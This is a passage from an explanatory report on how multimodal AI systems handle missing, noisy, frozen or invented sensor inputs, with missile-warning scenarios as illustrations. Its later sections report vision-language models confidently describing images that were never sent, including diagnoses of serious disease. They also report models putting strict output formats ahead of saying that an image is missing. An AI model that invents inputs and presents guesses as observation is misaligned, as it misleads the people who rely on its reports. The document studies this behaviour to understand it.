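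The training data for these models also had gaps, so exposure to missing data did not prevent the collapse. In missile warning, an accuracy figure would barely show the same failure, because a model that always answered "no attack" would have been right about intercontinental missiles every day so far.

### Training with sensors switched off

The most common way to prepare a network for a loss is modality dropout, which removes whole modalities at random during training. It works as follows:

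1. Take a training example with data from every sensor and the correct answer.
2. For each modality, draw a random number. With probability p, replace that modality's data with zeros or a "missing" token, and set its flag to 0 if the model has an availability mask.
3. If no modality is left, restore one.
4. Run the network, compare its output with the correct answer, which has not changed, and adjust the weights to reduce the error.
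5. Repeat with new random draws each time the example comes up.

Raising p, the probability of dropping each sensor during training, gives the network more examples with missing sensors but fewer with complete data. If sensors are dropped independently, four sensors with p = 0.3 would all be present in only 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, of the examples. With two sensors and p = 0.15, both would be present in 72 percent of the examples, and each would be the only one left in about 13 percent.

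A related method runs every training example both complete and without the image, with no random draws, and trains the network on both results. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* tested this on the sentence-and-picture task with three kinds of model. The table shows the F1 scores without the image. The share recovered is a share of the avoidable loss, which is the gap to the text-only model.

| Model | Ordinary training | Trained with and without image | Text-only model | Share of avoidable loss recovered |
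|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion with attention | 66.35 | 79.92 | 81.85 | 88% |
| Separate text and image encoders (CLIP) | 74.15 | 76.31 | 76.52 | 91% |
| Vision-language model (BLIP-2) | 70.64 | 75.05 | 77.51 | 64% |

Training for a missing input lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points when both inputs were present. That drop is small, but none of the three models quite reached the text-only score.

The correction mentioned earlier, rotating a single layer after training, raised the fusion model's score from 66.35 to 74.41, with almost no loss in performance when both inputs were present. It did not help the vision-language model at all.

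The same researchers tried three more elaborate, published methods for handling missing modalities on three datasets. In seven of the nine tests, these methods did worse than simply giving the ordinary model a blank image. The researchers point out that designers often build such methods for systems with more than two modalities, where more data remains after a loss. In these tests only text remained, which left the methods little to work with. A missile-warning system that has lost its radar would be in a similar position.

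Some driving systems combine modality dropout with a merging stage that can change how much each sensor counts. Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, use p = 0.15. For each place on the map, their network estimates a variance for the camera features and another for the lidar features, with a larger variance meaning less reliable features. A gate g, between 0 and 1, shifts weight towards the camera. It depends on clues such as how many lidar points fell on that spot. The fused feature is

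F = (g × C / v_C + (1 − g) × L / v_L) / (g / v_C + (1 − g) / v_L)

where C and L are the camera and lidar features and v_C and v_L their variances. Suppose g is 0.5, the camera's variance is 4 and the lidar's is 1. The camera then gets 20 percent of the weight. If the lidar fails and the network responds by raising g to 0.9 and the lidar's variance to 9, the camera's weight rises to 95 percent. Nothing in the formula forces this response. The network has to learn it, and modality dropout provides the examples.

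The gate also acts after an attention step has mixed lidar features into the camera features, so reducing the lidar's weight does not remove all of its influence. With both sensors working, MambaFusion scores 74.9 mAP on nuScenes, well above the detectors of 2022. Its main comparison of components leaves out modality dropout, so that score does not measure how much the dropout helps.

To isolate the effect of dropout, researchers have to train the same network with and without it. *PULSE* (Liang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with recordings of volunteers doing everyday tasks such as clearing a table. The network combines motion capture, muscle activity, eye tracking and small motion sensors on the hands. One version is trained with dropout at p = 0.3 and the other without dropout. Both are tested in eight situations: with all four sensors, with each sensor removed in turn, and with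 three of the sensors each used alone. The test with all four sensors shows how much accuracy is lost by training with dropout when every sensor is working.

### Separating what sensors share from what only one provides

Another approach is to change which features the network extracts from each sensor. Senti-iFusion gives each modality (words, voice and face) two encoders, one for shared features, which it has in common with the other modalities, and one for private features, which only it provides. Training penalises the squared distance between the modalities' shared features to make them more similar. A second penalty discourages overlap between a modality's shared and private features.

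The model then estimates how complete each modality is, from 0 to 1. If 60 percent of the words are missing, the correct score is 0.4. It uses that score to build a replacement:

replacement = score × own features + (1 − score) × (shared features of the other two)

If a modality is missing entirely, the score should be 0, and the replacement then consists only of shared features from the other two modalities, so the private features are lost.

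The gains so far are modest. Li and colleagues tested Senti-iFusion and rival models on clips of film reviews. Half the clips were missing one or two whole modalities, and every clip had smaller gaps. Senti-iFusion correctly classified 67.8 percent as positive or negative, compared with 67.2 percent for the best rival.

The results in *MuteBench* look better. ShaSpec, a design that also separates shared from private features, had the smallest average loss of the six architectures, 0.012. However, it also had the lowest scores on both intensive-care datasets when nothing was missing, and on one of them its AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.645 when 20 percent of the channels were removed. A small loss on these datasets is weak evidence for the design, because a model that has learned little from its sensors has little accuracy to lose when they fail. The heart recordings are stronger evidence, because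 there ShaSpec had both the highest score with complete data and the smallest drop among the three models of similar size.

Rebuilding the raw signal worked less well. Zheng and colleagues trained a generative model to fill gaps in heart recordings, which come from 12 electrode-based channels called leads. Filling the gaps improved average results when part of a lead was missing, but when whole leads were missing, it lowered AUROC in all six comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.028. The model processed each lead separately, so it had no measurements from which to reconstruct a missing one.

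Shared features can only replace information that both sensors capture, and infrared and radar capture little of the same information. Once a missile's engines stop, a network can't recover the radar's measurements of the coasting warheads from infrared data, because the infrared data contain no equivalent.

### The damage depends on which sensor fails

A single robustness score can hide large differences between sensors. The original TransFusion scored zero without lidar. When the 2022 benchmark removed five of its six cameras, its score fell only from 66.9 to 64.4, because the cameras had added little.

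MVX-Net was vulnerable to losing either sensor type. With five cameras gone and the lidar fully working, its score fell from 61.0 to 17.5, although a lidar-only detector scored 56.8 on the same dataset. On the other dataset, where cars have five cameras, its score fell by only about 5 points when it lost all but the front one. So even for one design, the drop depended on the data used to train and test it.

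In the film reviews, words mattered most. The six models that Li and colleagues compared classified 63 to 72 percent of clips correctly when the words were available, and 42 to 61 percent when they were missing. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 57.8 percent, so even the best result without words was only about 3 points higher.

Knowing which sensor is more informative is not enough to predict how much accuracy is lost when one is missing. For the memes, models trained on only text or only images scored almost the same (68.4 and 66.6), but the attention-based model trained on both lost 11.2 points without the image and 5.5 without the text. On the chest X-rays, the loss was larger without the text (11.0 points) than without the image (4.6). Zheng and colleagues note that training tends to favour some modalities over others, so many models rely on one and underuse the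 rest.

In the activity recordings in *PULSE*, the sensors differed widely in how well they identified which task a volunteer was doing. Motion capture alone reached an F1 score of 0.449 (out of 1), the hand sensors 0.332 and muscle activity 0.202. The best combination of all three scored 0.438, no better than motion capture alone. A test that averaged over the loss of each sensor would therefore mix one serious failure, the loss of motion capture, with two that hardly mattered.

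Developers of a missile-warning model would therefore need to measure separately how much accuracy it loses without radar and without infrared, because the network may not depend most on the sensor that engineers consider better.

### Tolerating a loss can hide it

All these training methods are meant to keep the output as good as it was with every sensor working. The 2022 benchmark measures this by dividing a detector's average performance under faults by its performance without them. TransFusion scores 0.98 for camera faults. The score would not rise if a detector also reported "five cameras lost", although its user would be much better informed.

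Some methods train the network to remove signs that data is missing. Senti-iFusion learns to make the features it rebuilds from incomplete data match those it would have computed from complete data. The closer the match, the less the later stages of the network can reflect that data was missing.

This can be a problem even when a model uses the remaining evidence perfectly. In the earlier invented example, an infrared alarm with the radar dead meant a 49.5 percent probability of attack. Suppose the infrared false-alarm probability in the training data were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio for the alarm would then be 0.98 / 0.00001 = 98,000, which would raise the odds of attack from 1:1,000 to 98:1, a probability of 99.0 percent. A confirming radar track would multiply the odds by 95 and raise the probability to 99.99 percent.

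Both results are correct if the false-alarm figure is correct, and they would look almost the same on a screen. But dual phenomenology exists partly because such figures can be wrong, as the 1983 false alarm caused by sunlit clouds showed. If a similar infrared error occurred, a model trained to work without radar could report "attack, 99 percent" without indicating that the independent check was missing.

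In driving, the ability to tolerate a missing sensor is usually welcome, since a car that loses a camera at speed still has to steer. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* warns that making models more robust may encourage people to use them in settings where they can still be wrong. In missile warning, an officer needs to know when the radar is lost, but a model successfully trained for that loss could leave the verdict on the screen unchanged when it happens.

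## Can a degraded sensor do more harm than a dead one?

A radar that sends bad data can do more harm than one that sends nothing. A model designed to handle missing inputs can leave out a silent radar, but the availability mask still marks a noisy, frozen or delayed feed as present, so the feed usually keeps its weight in the model's output. Whether a degraded radar does more harm than a dead one depends on how wrong its data are and how much weight they keep.

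### A weighted average with one bad sensor

An invented example with two sensors shows where the balance lies. Both estimate the position of the same flying object along a line. Sensor A's error has a variance (average squared error) of 4 km² and sensor B's a variance of 1 km², so their typical errors are 2 km and 1 km. The errors are independent and average out to zero. The best weights are proportional to one divided by the variance, which gives A a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of 0.8. If V is B's variance, the variance of the weighted average is

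0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × V

With both sensors working, V is 1 and the result is 0.80, which is better than either sensor alone. The table shows what happens if B gets noisier.

| B's variance (km²) | Error variance with B at its old weight | Error variance without B | Error variance with B reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (working) | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.72 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.40 |
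| 25 | 16.16 | 4.00 | 3.45 |

Once B's variance passes 6, the average would be more accurate without B. At a variance of 25, the typical error is 4 km with B and 2 km without it.

In the last column, the weights change to match B's new variance, and B then always helps a little. So the harm comes from the outdated weight. A system with an exact estimate of B's current noise would never need to switch B off, but that estimate is difficult to get during operation.

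A weak sensor becomes harmful after a smaller relative increase in noise than a strong one. B's variance can rise to six times its normal level before B does more harm than good, but A reaches that point at a variance of 9, only 2.25 times its normal level. A adds little even when it works well, so a modest amount of extra noise cancels its contribution. However, A's low weight limits the damage that noise can do.

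### Corrupted and missing data compared

One experiment found this effect with real sensors. *When Gradient Optimization Is Not Enough* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a training method called DAGR, which adds two penalties. The first spreads out the features that one modality's encoder gives to different examples. The second keeps the features that different modalities give to the same example within a set distance of each other.

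The researchers used recordings of 39 people performing 55 actions near three kinds of radio sensor: short-wavelength radar, Wi-Fi and RFID (the radio tags used to track goods). They trained the network on the first 14 trials of each action and tested it on the other six, about 12,900 samples. To test robustness, they damaged one sensor's data and left the other two alone. They deleted a growing share of its features, added increasingly strong random noise, or removed the data from random stretches of time.

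For RFID, partly corrupted input could do more harm than no input. Xia and colleagues suggest that misleading signals interfere with the fusion. They report the effect for only this one of the three sensors, and they show it only in graphs, without exact figures. They also say accuracy falls steadily as corruption gets worse, which cannot be quite right for RFID if accuracy recovers once the input is gone.

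RFID was the weak sensor in this system. With clean data, the baseline network recognized 82.3 percent of actions from radar alone, 64.6 percent from Wi-Fi alone and 41.6 percent from RFID alone. Radar and Wi-Fi together reached 89.9 percent, and adding RFID raised that only to 90.1 percent. Like sensor A in the example, RFID added so little that slight corruption could outweigh its benefit. In a second baseline network, adding clean RFID data lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 90.5 percent.

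In another study, missing inputs reduced a model's performance more than corrupted ones did. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (Palo, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that predicts deaths within 48 hours from four kinds of hospital data. Its AUROC was 0.869 with complete data, 0.856 on average with one corrupted input and 0.798 on average with missing inputs. The comparison is unequal, because the corruption tests damaged one input at a time while the other tests removed up to three of the four. Still, these results give no reason to expect that corrupted data usually do more harm than missing data.

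### Training on a mixture of faults

Modality dropout prepares a network only for complete losses. Hosseini and colleagues extend it to partial faults in a model that aims a radio beam at a passing car. During training, each sample has a 50 percent chance of staying clean, a 20 percent chance of having one modality partly degraded, and a 20 percent chance of losing one modality. In the remaining 10 percent, one modality is missing and another is degraded.

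The camera faults include blur, fog, noise, blocked patches and missing frames. The lidar can lose points or part of its view. The GPS position can have a constant error, drift further off with each time step, or freeze at its first value for all five steps.

The model trained on faults did better than the same network trained only on clean data under every fault the researchers tested. Its advantage was largest when the lidar was missing and the camera was blurred, where its first choice of beam was right 32 percentage points more often. That is a large gain, since even with every sensor working the first choice is right only about half the time, though neighbouring beams often work almost as well. Among the GPS faults, freezing did the most damage to the model trained on clean data.

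Training on faults did not lower accuracy on clean data. In 100 consecutive clean samples, the right beam was among the fault-trained model's top three choices 76 times, compared with 69 for the ordinary model, and its longest run of successes was 32 samples instead of 16. But 100 consecutive samples are weak evidence, and one or two lucky predictions could join two short runs into a long one.

The model also outperformed the ordinary one under harsher faults than it had trained on. The blur filter was 40 pixels wide instead of 7, the lidar lost 70 percent of its occupied cells instead of 40 percent, and the scale of the GPS drift was 7.5 times as large. But the test included no new kinds of fault. Hosseini and colleagues call the robustness "distribution-dependent" and expect reliable performance only in conditions that the training data represent well.

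### Scoring each sensor's reliability

A network can instead try to do what the last column of the table does and change a sensor's weight when its data get worse. ReliFusion, a detector for driverless cars that Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025) present in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*, works as follows:

1. As in BEVFusion, separate networks place lidar and camera features on a shared map. The camera features also draw on earlier frames.
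2. A small network condenses each sensor's features into a list of 128 numbers. Training makes the lidar and camera lists similar for unaltered data from the same scene and pushes them apart for corrupted data.
3. Another layer turns each list, z, into a reliability score, C = σ(Wz + b). W and b are learned, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12.
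4. An attention stage uses the camera features to select relevant lidar information, and the lidar features to select relevant camera information.
5. The network multiplies the lidar information by the lidar's score and the camera information by the camera's score, then adds the results.

If the lidar's score fell from 0.88 to 0.12, its contribution would shrink to about a seventh. But as with MambaFusion's gate, a low score doesn't remove all of a sensor's influence. In step 4, a corrupted camera still helps select which lidar information the network uses, whatever the camera's score.

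Sadeghian and colleagues measured what each part contributes by adding the parts one at a time and scoring the detector's mean average precision (mAP) on nuScenes with damaged lidar data.

| Lidar fault | Basic network | With attention across camera views and time | With attention between sensors added | With reliability scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View limited to 180 degrees | 33.3 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 52.4 |
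| View limited to 120 degrees | 25.4 | 36.6 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| No lidar points | 5.1 | 17.2 | 20.4 | 24.6 |
| Points on objects dropped at a 50% rate | 38.6 | 45.4 | 50.3 | 53.1 |

The reliability scores added between 2.8 and 4.6 points, but most of the improvement came from the other parts, especially the use of several camera views and earlier frames.

In these tests, the dead lidar did the most harm. All four faults remove lidar points and leave the rest correct, so a partly working lidar still helps. The tests do not show how lidar data that are complete but wrong would affect the scores.

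Step 2 would also be hard to transfer to missile warning because it assumes that two healthy sensors observe the same scene, as a car's lidar and cameras do. A network trained to treat agreement as normal might give a healthy sensor a low score during the 15 minutes or so when only the infrared satellites can detect an attack. Dual phenomenology is also meant to reveal disagreement between the sensors.

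### Faults the score has not learned

A trained network produces the reliability score, so the score can be wrong. Palo and colleagues tested this with faults that were absent from their model's training. As in CoPoE, each modality supplies an estimate and its precision, but their model multiplies each precision by a learned reliability weight between 0 and 1.

One task was to detect an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and 50 laboratory measurements. When the researchers replaced laboratory values with random numbers, the model's weight for the laboratory data fell from 0.366 to 0.107, as it should. But when they added strong noise to the ECG, its weight rose to 0.513, even though the model's accuracy dropped.

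The model multiplies each modality's weight by its precision, and training constrains only the product, so the weight alone does not determine the modality's influence. A display that showed the weight as a measure of sensor health would still have been misleading. During training, the model was not given information about which inputs were corrupted, and its weights were adjusted only according to whether its final answers were right.

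A more direct approach is to add a known amount of noise to the data and train a small network to estimate the amount. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, after finding faults in older scoring methods. When they tested one widely used method on video clips of actors expressing emotions, it hardly changed the video's weight under mild noise and still gave the video considerable weight under extreme noise.

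Changing the weights can do worse than leaving them fixed. The network already relied more on the sound, which is easier to learn from, and a low reliability score for the video then reduced the video's influence a second time. Wei, Zhang and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much the output changes when they remove each modality.

They then corrupted half the data with bell-curve (Gaussian) noise. Their model's accuracy on the clips fell from 70.0 percent to 67.5 with moderate noise and 63.0 with strong noise, while the best rival's fell from 68.6 to 60.3 and 56.1. They had trained their noise estimator only on Gaussian noise, but the model also worked with "salt" noise, scoring 68.3 and 64.5 percent. *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026) reports a similar result for noise levels absent from training. Its learned quality estimate remained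 reliable, while two rival methods lost accuracy.

Learned scores can therefore carry over to unfamiliar noise, although the ECG result shows that they do not always. Some also cannot show when both sensors are unreliable. In the method of Wei, Zhang and colleagues, the weights of two modalities always add up to one, so the weights are the same when both sensors are equally noisy as when both work equally well.

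### Frozen and delayed feeds

A frozen feed is a harder test because the picture is out of date but otherwise normal. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes software for adding faults to driving data, has no severity scale for freezes.

ReliFusion calculates the lidar's score from the lidar's own features. A frozen frame keeps producing the same features, so it gets the same score as when it was live. The other two methods also score each modality from its own data, and a noise estimator should find no extra noise in a genuine recording. None of the three experiments includes a frozen feed, but under these formulas the scores can't depend on a frame's age.

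In the weighted-average example, suppose the object moves 1 km every second and sensor B freezes. After t seconds, B's reading is t km out of date, and the average squared error is 0.8 + 0.64t². This exceeds 4, the value without B, after 2.2 seconds. After 10 seconds the typical error is 8 km, four times what it would be if B were dead. Unlike random noise, this error does not average out over several readings.

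A short delay can do harm too. *Timealign* (2024) tested a driving detector designed to tolerate badly aligned sensors. When the lidar lagged by one frame, accuracy fell for every type of object. A delay puts each car and pedestrian out of place by a different amount, depending on how it moved. One correction therefore can't fix the whole scene, as it can when a badly mounted sensor shifts everything in the same way.

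Sensitivity to timing varies between models. *DVLO4D* (2025) estimates a vehicle's movement from cameras and lidar. Halving the lidar's frame rate raised DVLO4D's error by 2.7 percent and a rival model's by 15.1 percent. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), the model that performed best without delay was highly sensitive to late data, so a test with perfect timing would have favoured it despite this weakness.

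Old data can still be better than none. *LiDAR-Event Stereo Fusion with Hallucinations* (2024) combines lidar with cameras that record changes in brightness to estimate distances. Its estimates were worse with lidar data up to 100 milliseconds old than with fresh data, but still clearly better than with no lidar. Little moves far in that time, and sensor B in the example likewise remains useful for the first two seconds.

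In missile warning, a radar feed could freeze on an empty sky and stay frozen for much longer. In the earlier invented example, the first empty frame cut the probability of attack to 4.7 percent. If the model treated a copy of that frame as independent evidence, the probability would fall to 0.25 percent. Each further copy would lower the probability further, although the radar had supplied no new information.

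Deliberate interference could also produce false but plausible data. An adversary would want the data to look normal, so a score trained on accidental noise might rate the false data highly.

A simple check outside the network could catch some frozen feeds, because raw radar data is noisy and two identical frames in a row suggest a fault. But the check would miss a feed that ran ten minutes late, because its frames would still change. It also wouldn't work on lists of tracks, which are identical whenever the sky is empty.

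## When does a model invent the input it did not receive?

Frozen frames and false tracks come from outside the model, but a model can also produce the missing data itself. Engineers sometimes train a network to estimate the missing modality from the others. In other cases, the model produces output as if the missing input had arrived, even though nobody intended it to estimate that input.

### Rebuilding a modality on purpose

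An imputation network learns from recordings made while every sensor was working. Modality hallucination, a technique from 2016, is an early example. It finds objects in colour images with the help of depth images that are available only during training:

1. Train one network to find objects in colour images and another to find them in depth images of the same scenes.
2. Add a third network that receives only the colour image. Train it to find objects too, but also penalise the squared difference between its internal features and those the depth network computes for the same scene.
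3. In use, with no depth camera, run the colour image through the colour network and the third network, and average their scores.

The third network uses only the colour image to produce features that resemble depth features. The combination found objects more accurately than networks trained on colour images alone.

SMIL, a method from 2021, generates a compact representation of the missing modality from the available ones. According to Moayedikia, it stays reasonably accurate when one modality is missing but gets worse when several are. It also gives no estimate of how accurate its filled-in values are, so the output stage cannot distinguish a close estimate from a poor one.

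Senti-iFusion and PRIMO are current methods of this kind. So far, filling in whole modalities has produced small measured gains, and in MuteBench, filling in whole missing ECG leads made the results worse.

### A filled-in radar track confirms nothing

Suppose the infrared satellites raise an alarm while the radar is down, and an imputation network fills in the track the radar would probably show. The infrared and radar channels now agree, but that agreement was guaranteed because the network computed the radar track from the infrared data.

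If the imputation network fills in a track after every infrared alarm, the earlier hypothetical figures show the difference between a real track and a filled-in one.

| | Working radar shows a track | Filled-in radar shows a track |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real infrared alarms | 950 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 false infrared alarms | 10 | 1,000 |
| Likelihood ratio of a track | 95 | 1 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 should leave the probability of attack at 49.5 percent, but an output stage that treats the filled-in track as real raises it to 98.9 percent.

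This holds for any imputation network, however good. Let Y be whether an attack is under way, X the infrared data and R = g(X) the radar estimate that the network g computes from them. Anyone who knows X can work out R, so R adds nothing:

p(Y | X, R) = p(Y | X)

In information theory, this limit is called the data-processing inequality, I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; X), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing the infrared data cannot add information about an attack. Drawing the estimate at random, as PRIMO does, doesn't avoid the limit, because the random numbers have nothing to do with whether an attack is under way.

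The imputation network's estimate can add evidence to the infrared data only if the network also receives another measurement, such as the last frames from before the radar failed or data from a second radar. An officer would need to know how old those measurements were and what area they covered.

The training data are not evidence about the present event either. A network can learn from them what a radar usually shows when a satellite detects a plume, but not what is in the sky now.

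The worst consequence for dual phenomenology is that the filled-in channel repeats the infrared sensor's mistakes. In the 1983 false alarm, a radar estimate computed from the Soviet satellite's data would probably have shown missiles too, whereas a real radar would have detected none. A filled-in channel would also agree with the infrared sensor more often than a real radar does, so a monitor that checked only for agreement would not detect the problem.

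### What a good estimate can still do

Imputation can still make a verdict more accurate. The data-processing inequality limits the evidence available from the infrared data, but a network may use only part of that evidence. Unlike a block of zeros, a plausible estimate of the missing input could keep the network's features within their training range, and so keep its output close to 49.5 percent.

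Modality hallucination improves accuracy in a similar way. During training, the third network learns from depth images which details of a colour image indicate an object's shape. It can then extract more of the information already in a colour image.

Filling in missing radar data is safer if engineers train the output stage on the same kind of estimates. It can then learn that a filled-in track always accompanies an infrared alarm and therefore deserves no extra weight. The danger is greater if they train the output stage on real radar data and add the imputation network later. The output stage has then learned to treat a radar track as strong, independent evidence, and it has not learned to give an estimate less weight.

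A filled-in radar picture on a display might help an officer see where the radar would be expected to detect missiles, but without a clear label it would look like a second sensor's report.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, often invent a missing input even without an imputation network. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent such models questions about images without attaching the images. Their test set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from X-rays to floor plans. One question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray".

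The researchers gave no further instructions, except to add "Answer based on the image" to a few prompts that could otherwise have been mistaken for general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 then judged the replies, counting each one as a "mirage" unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described absent images more than 60 percent of the time on average. Researchers who test models on real images often tell them to base their statements on the visual evidence, because this improves scores. When Asadi and colleagues gave that instruction without supplying an image, the rate rose to between 90 and 100 percent for most models.

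The invented details were specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate number and a crowd of exactly ninety-eight people. Models also contradicted one another. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide they had not been given, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The judge checked only whether a reply admitted that the image was missing or expressed doubt, so the rates may include some confident replies that did not describe an image. The rates were also measured through the models' APIs, not their chat applications. In the chat applications, the models noticed missing images more often, but they produced mirages at similar rates when the researchers added the words "Number of attachments: 1". Those words falsely indicated that an image was attached, much like an availability mask that marks a dead sensor as present.

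The researchers in the medical experiment used a similar phrase. They told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked it to describe the image and give a diagnosis. They repeated the request 200 times for each of five image types: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common single results, but diagnoses of disease were more common in total. The model often diagnosed conditions that need urgent treatment, including melanoma and a severe type of heart attack.

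This result comes from one model and a prompt that contained a false statement. The false statement is realistic, though, since software may record an upload as complete when the file never arrived.

### Good scores without the images

A model that invents its input can still answer many questions correctly. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard image tests with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy. The table shows three of the models on three of the tests, with percentages calculated from the researchers' counts of correct answers. Random guessing would score roughly 20 to 25 percent.

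| Test | GPT-5.1, without / with images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without / with images | Gemini 3 Pro, without / with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |
| Medical knowledge | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
| Academic subjects | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro gained more points from images than it scored without them in microscopy, where images added 36.7 points, and in medical knowledge, where they added 39.9. These results do not quite support the researchers' claim that every model scored more points without images than it gained from adding them.

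Much of the remaining accuracy comes from clues in the questions. To show how well a model can do with such clues alone, the researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On new questions from the same collection, it outperformed all the image-reading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written, which would not help it diagnose a patient.

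When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests in the table. On the academic test, it scored higher in 23 of 30 subjects when it was not told, lower in five and the same in two.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in a more cautious mode when it is told it is guessing, and relies less on hidden patterns in the questions. That is possible, but the extra instruction also asked for a written reason, so the two conditions differed in more than whether the model was told it was guessing. The comparison covered only one model.

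The result still suggests a risk that a developer who chose between designs by accuracy alone might prefer the one that gives the model no signal when an input is missing.

### Two ways to answer without looking

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue that a model may take these answers from clues in the text, or it may form internal features like those of a real image and answer from them.

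They looked for evidence inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They asked each question with and without its image. If both replies gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like", because the image had apparently made no difference. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict this label from the model's internal values when it had the image.

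On radiology questions, the probes were right 75 percent of the time for Ovis and 72 percent for Qwen, where chance would give 50. A classifier that received only the words of the replies was right about 62 and 59 percent of the time, so the internal values contained information that the wording did not. A second type of probe, which used the difference between the internal values with and without the image, reached 97 and 96 percent. Part of that accuracy follows from how the labels are defined, because they already depend on how similar the two replies are.

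The evidence for two separate mechanisms comes from comparing test sets. In the radiology test, 98 percent of mirage-like replies were to questions that seemed impossible to answer without the picture, compared with 58 percent in the academic test and 50 percent in the medical-knowledge test. For Ovis, the text of the radiology questions also made the right answer less likely on average than an empty prompt did, but the text of the other two tests made it more likely. If the text helps so little, some other process must produce the confident radiology answers, and one candidate is an internal stand-in for the image.

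Ben-Levi and colleagues call this a hypothesis because they found correlations but did not test whether changing the internal features changed the answers. If it is right, a sensor-fusion network might also form radar-like features from infrared data without being trained to.

### Why training permits it

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces the behaviour to the training objective, which penalises wrong answers. A model that ignores the image is therefore penalised only for missing the information the image would have added to the question, which the paper measures as the mutual information between image and answer given the question.

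For example, suppose the text of a yes/no question points to the right answer with 90 percent probability, and adding the image makes the answer certain. Ignoring the image then adds 0.47 bits per question to the model's average loss. If the text alone gives 99 percent, ignoring the image adds only 0.08 bits. Similarly, if infrared data alone could nearly always determine the right answer in the training examples, learning to use the radar would barely reduce a missile-warning network's training loss.

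The usual training data also contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so training does not determine how the model answers such a question. Ahmed and colleagues propose that the model in effect fills in the image that the question makes most likely and answers about that image.

Their formula begins with marginalisation, which averages the answers over all the images that might have been there. A model that did only this would behave correctly. If 60 percent of the chest X-rays in its training data were normal, it would give "normal" a probability of 60 percent. The model makes a mistake when it replaces the average with the single most likely image. Here that image is a normal X-ray, so the model describes a normal X-ray as if it were looking at one. The researchers assume this replacement happens and do not observe it inside a model.

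The theory also offers an explanation for the bias towards disease. People tend to collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy, so disease is more common in training data than among patients.

Missile-warning data would be skewed in the same direction, because designers need many examples of attacks and would have to simulate them. In the earlier hypothetical example, a working radar would show a track after 47.5 percent of infrared alarms. In a training set where half the examples are attacks, it would show one after 95 percent. A network that had learned from this set to replace a missing radar reading with the most likely one would therefore fill in a track. Even if the output stage used the correct prior odds, it would report a 98.9 percent probability of attack instead of 49.5 percent.

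### Later models and strict output formats

Training can reduce such answers, but the improvement does not always last. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tasks in which OpenAI removed an image or other important input and rewarded the model for replying that it could not do the task. When OpenAI then tested GPT-5 on questions about charts with all the charts removed, it classed 9 percent of the replies as deceptive, compared with 87 percent for the earlier model o3.

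Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported higher rates on a test of the same kind:

| Model | Strict output format | Lenient output format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54.0% |

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 prioritized following strict format instructions, such as "Only output an integer", over reporting that the image was missing. This explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose with lenient formats.

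A missile-warning classifier whose only outputs are "attack" and "no attack" has the strictest possible format.

Models released in 2026 still answer questions about useless images. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque et al., 2026) tested 14 models with equal numbers of matching images, wrong images of the same kind, wrong images of another kind, and black images. It reports mirages as a share of all inputs, so a model that never declined would score 75 percent. The table converts these figures to the share of bad images that each model answered about.

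| Model | Ordinary question | Asked to classify the image first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |

For the ordinary questions, an automated judge looked only for uncertainty in the reply, so it may have counted some replies as accepting the wrong image when they had confidently described it for what it was. Even so, the gap between the columns suggests that these models can often recognise a useless image but seldom do so unless the prompt asks them to. Weaker models gained less from being asked, and BLIP-2 still accepted every bad image when asked to classify it first.

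Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a poor way to detect an invented answer. For one open model, Miah and colleagues collected 11 answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied. This measure distinguished matching images from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. A model can invent much the same image every time, and agreement among its answers then confirms little, just as infrared data gain little support from a radar estimate computed from them.

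### Teaching a model to decline

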